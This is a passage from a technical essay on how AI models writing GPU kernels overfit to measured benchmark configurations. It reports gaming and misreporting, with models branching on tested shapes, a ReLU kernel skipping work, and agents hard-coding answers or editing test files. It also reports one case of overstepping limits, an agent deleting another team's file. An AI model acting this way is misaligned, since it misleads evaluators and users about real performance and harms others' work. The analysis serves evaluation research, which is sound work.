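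For correctness, ω² may be close to zero anyway, since extra random inputs exposed no further faults when Ouyang and colleagues tried them.

### Code that can tell which case it is in

A photo given to a classifier doesn't come with anything identifying it as a particular test item, but a kernel has to receive its dimensions and parameters as arguments. The kernel can therefore recognise a measured configuration with one comparison, and then do something completely different from what it does everywhere else.

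Interpolating between tested sizes is unreliable because a kernel's speed and correctness can change abruptly with size. Opus 4.7's hmc kernel was fast and correct at 16 and 32 dimensions but wrong at 24. Abrupt changes can also occur without any branch in the code. In an NVIDIA example, making a matrix half a percent wider required a second wave of tiles, which roughly doubled the run time.

Another difference is that many people need a kernel for only one shape, whereas nobody needs a classifier that works only on its 1,000 test photos. A gap between sample and population therefore always counts against a classifier, but a kernel's generalisation error is undefined until someone states which shapes it must handle. GPT-5.5's kernel for Problem 92 has no generalisation error if it is only called with 64 channels and a large one if it is also called with 128, although its code and timings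 are the same in both cases.

### What reuse costs

The loop also tests every candidate on the same configurations. By the tenth round, the kernel depends on what happened in the first nine, so it no longer predates the sample. Gallego derives a limit on how misleading the scores can then become, assuming that the configurations were at least drawn at random:

$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

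B is the range of possible scores (100 percentage points for a fraction of the roofline), N is the number of measured configurations, k is the number of bits of feedback the search receives, and β is the risk of error the tester accepts. With probability at least 1 − β, no kernel the search tries has a population score more than r below its sample score.

Apart from the model's own random choices, its next kernel depends only on the feedback so far. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 2¹⁰ possible sequences, so they can lead the model to only a limited number of kernels. For k answers, the formula allows for 2ᵏ⁺¹ kernels, or 2,048 when k is 10, and makes the margin wide enough to cover them all at once.

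The least that a loop can reveal in each round is one bit, namely whether the new kernel beat the best so far. For ten rounds, three configurations and 95% confidence,

$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{11\times0.693+2.996}{2\times3}}\approx1.33\,B$$

No score can be wrong by more than its whole range, B, so a margin of 1.33B guarantees nothing. If each throughput figure counts as 64 bits, Gallego's loop reveals 1,920 bits over three configurations and ten rounds, much more than one bit. The table also includes a kernel written before the sample was drawn, for which the numerator in the standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, is only ln(1/β).

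| What the search learned | Margin with three configurations | Configurations needed for a margin of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the kernel predates the sample | 0.71B | 150 |
| Ten one-bit comparisons | 1.33B | 530 |
| Ten rounds of full feedback | 14.9B | 67,000 |

Three configurations would be too few even without a search. Reusing them during a search multiplies the number required by about 3.5 if the loop reveals one bit per round, and by more than 400 if it reveals everything. The last row is very pessimistic, because a model can't use the final digits of a noisy timing. The guarantee fails in that case, but the scores may still be right.

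Gallego concludes that, with this much feedback, the held-out test is the only measurement left. The held-out configuration has not been reused, but each task has only one, and Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 1.22B for a sample of one. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is general, whereas one wrong answer inside the stated domain proves that it is not.

### How branches exploit reuse

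Gallego also proves a matching lower bound by constructing a search that inflates its own score. Suppose a test has 48 cases drawn at random from 12 equally likely sizes. Each size appears four times on average, but by chance some appear more often. The search arranges the sizes in pairs. For each pair, it submits a kernel that is fast on one size and slow on the other, and checks whether that kernel beats an ordinary one. The result shows which of the two sizes appears more often in the test.

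After six such questions, the search builds a kernel that is fast on the commoner size in every pair and slow on the rarer one. Over the whole population, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the kernel is no better than the ordinary one. Its sample score is still higher, on average by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

where m is the number of sizes and σ is how far a branch can raise or lower the score. If σ is half the score range, the guaranteed inflation in this example is about 3 points out of 100, and in Gallego's simulation it was about 14. The search asks m/2 questions, so k is m/2 and the inflation is proportional to √(k/N). Like the upper bound, it rises with more feedback and falls with more test cases, so only the constant factors leave room for improvement.

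The proof shows that a search designed to inflate its score can do so with very little feedback. Gallego describes it as showing why gaming is inevitable, which is too strong. Whether language models do anything similar has to be tested, and the evidence that they do is the 30% of wins that failed to transfer.

### When branches stop working

The constructed search succeeds because its branches cover every size in the population. With a vast number of possible sizes, a short list of branches covers almost none of them. Gallego proves a converse for kernels whose branches name at most L exact values. If no single value has a probability above μ_max, the average inflation is at most

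$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu_{\max}}{N}}$$

For ten named sizes and three test sizes drawn from 100,000 equally likely ones, the limit is 0.037σ, which is negligible. For three named moduli and three tests drawn from those same moduli, the limit is 2σ. This is the full difference between a branch's best and worst possible results, so the formula gives no useful limit in this case.

The proof adds up errors over a list of named values that doesn't depend on which sizes the tester draws, so it covers held-out sizes that the model never sees, but not measured ones. If a search measures three random sizes and its feedback includes them, the model can write a fast branch for each, and the sample score rises by the full σ. Putting L = 3 into the formula would give a limit of 0.011σ, about 90 times too small. Drawing new sizes in every round would prevent this. Gallego mentions refreshing the tests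 between rounds but leaves it to future work.

A kernel can also overfit without naming a particular size. A condition such as `N < 1024` covers a range, which can include a large share of the sizes. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely sizes and 50 comparisons, a search that split the sizes into ranges inflated its score about 47 times as much as a search that named individual sizes. A strategy fitted to the data, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the bucket-scatter task, needs no condition on the configuration.

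The theorems differ most from practice in that real test grids are small and fixed. A search with three known configurations can tune for each one directly, without discovering which sizes are common, and only the score range limits the inflation. Gallego checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this can't establish that a real search meets their assumptions. The theorems are useful for deciding which axes to hold out, but they don't predict how often kernels will fail.

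### Earlier forms of the same problem

The upper bound comes from *adaptive data analysis*, the study of what happens when people choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers analysts who repeatedly use the same held-out data, and proposes putting an algorithm between them and the data. The algorithm adds noise and reveals very little as long as the held-out results agree with those on the training data.

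*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Gallego's loop also keeps only kernels that improve on the best, but it reports the score of every attempt. Neither remedy would work for a test with three configurations, because even one bit of feedback per round is too much. Either could work for a kernel benchmark with several hundred shapes.

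Heavy reuse of a test set does not always do much damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder images, not to reuse. The original set has 50,000 images, and for 100 one-bit comparisons on that many cases, Gallego's formula gives a margin below 3 points. A kernel search has only three test cases, and the generated code can include checks that distinguish between them.

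Automated program repair is a closer parallel. A repair tool takes a program with a bug, tries many small edits, and accepts one that makes all the tests pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues gave two such tools one set of tests and judged the patches with an independent set. The tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something. They did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted.

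In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches from three program repair tools. Most were wrong and equivalent to deleting some functionality. As in kernel search, people choose the tests, the tool reuses them, and the code can treat any case separately. The main difference is that repair tests check only correctness, whereas most of the kernels that failed to transfer in Gallego's experiments were still correct but no longer fast.

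*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. A language model judging the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Kernels are harder to judge this way because a kernel that runs out of registers in an unmeasured mode can look completely normal, whereas hard-coded answers are visible in the source.

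### Distribution shift, contamination and reward hacking

Several other problems can also make a benchmark score misleading, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example with kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A random sample is unrepresentative by chance | Three randomly drawn sizes all happen to suit the kernel |
| Distribution shift | The inputs in use differ from the inputs in the test | A team tunes a kernel on short texts, and its users send long ones |
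| Data contamination | The model has already seen the test | A model learns a held-out modulus from a public repository and writes a branch for it |
| Reward hacking | The code scores well by exploiting the test | A ReLU kernel returns its input unchanged |
| Overfitting to measured configurations | The search keeps code because it does well on the configurations it measures | The fft3d kernel has fast code for the measured sizes and a very slow fallback path |

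Distribution shift can hurt a kernel written without any search, such as one that a person wrote ten years ago for smaller matrices. The bucket-scatter kernel was affected by both overfitting and distribution shift, because the search favoured a strategy for evenly spread data and the held-out data was skewed. Contamination usually makes the failure rate look too low, because it helps a narrow kernel pass the held-out test.

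Reward hacking overlaps most with overfitting. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for training that leads models to "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut is both a hack and an overfitted kernel, because it skips the work, and only at the tested shape. Its Ising kernel does all the work at every size but is slower at some, so it hardly counts as a hack.

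Some benchmark exploits have nothing to do with shape. Lange and colleagues ran their search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13x over PyTorch. The average fell to 1.49x after they removed the tasks they considered flawed. They excluded a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, if its outputs barely changed with the random seed or the input, or if they were nearly uniform along some axis. They also used a language model to find tasks whose PyTorch code was wasteful. In total, they listed almost 90 of the 200 tasks as flawed, about 60 of them only for wasteful code.

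One of the flawed tasks averages a tensor over its channels, leaving a single channel, then applies a softmax across channels. A softmax over one number is always 1, so the correct output is the same constant everywhere. The generated kernel wrote that constant and was 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source still contains the loops for the preceding convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. Testing at other shapes would not expose any error, because the flaw is in the task and the constant is correct at those shapes too.

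Another task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a complete matrix multiplication. The generated kernel multiplies each row by one number and was 51 times as fast. This is a sensible optimisation of a wasteful baseline, and the saving applies at any large size, although Lange and colleagues present it as an example of cheating. If 3.13 is an arithmetic mean over the 200 tasks, these two kernels account for about 0.87 of it.

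The printed code for the diagonal kernel also contains a fault that does depend on shape. Each thread block covers 8 rows and 128 columns and writes to every position, using zeros for positions outside the matrix. With 1,000 columns, the last block extends 24 positions past the end of each row, and its zeros land on the first 24 entries of the next row. They may overwrite correct results, depending on which thread writes last. The code includes an incorrect comment that it writes only inside the matrix. Fixing the task's baseline would leave this fault in the kernel, and removing the task because of its baseline would hide it.

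### Does it matter what the model intended?

Gallego's prompts stated the scoring rule but never told a model to game the test. Some models still gave the benchmark as their reason for adding a branch. Opus 4.7 did so for sumcheck, and GPT-5.5 did so when it added a path for grids with a side of 256.

These remarks show that the models had identified which cases counted. They are weak evidence of an intention to cheat, because the prompt's stated goal was speed on exactly those cases, and putting a special path in front of a general one is normal engineering.

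The model's intentions make no difference to someone whose program becomes slower, but they matter more when choosing a remedy. If selection alone produces narrow code, measuring more varied configurations should help. A model that deliberately disguises a shortcut may also adapt to the new tests, and its explanations become less trustworthy. Gallego advises limiting what any search could learn from the feedback instead of trying to judge motives. This is sound because it works in both cases, but it also withholds detailed feedback that helps models write faster kernels.

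It is less clear whether asking for general code would help. Gallego argues that rules in the prompt do not work, because the sumcheck kernel read the degree at run time, as instructed, but then branched on it. But that instruction didn't forbid branches, and Gallego didn't compare it with a stronger one. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety thinks that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A simple test would be to run the same searches with and without a sentence such as "We will also time this kernel at sizes you have not seen."

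Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 as a public record of AI models' results on safety tests. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating there includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

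Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. IT Brew reports a cheating rate of 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

Gray Swan's tracker does not test whether a kernel's speed transfers to other input shapes, so a low cheating rate is little evidence that it does. Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication kernel slowed down on the held-out configuration, but it gave correct results and involved no tampering, so there would have been no reason for a test for cheating to flag it.
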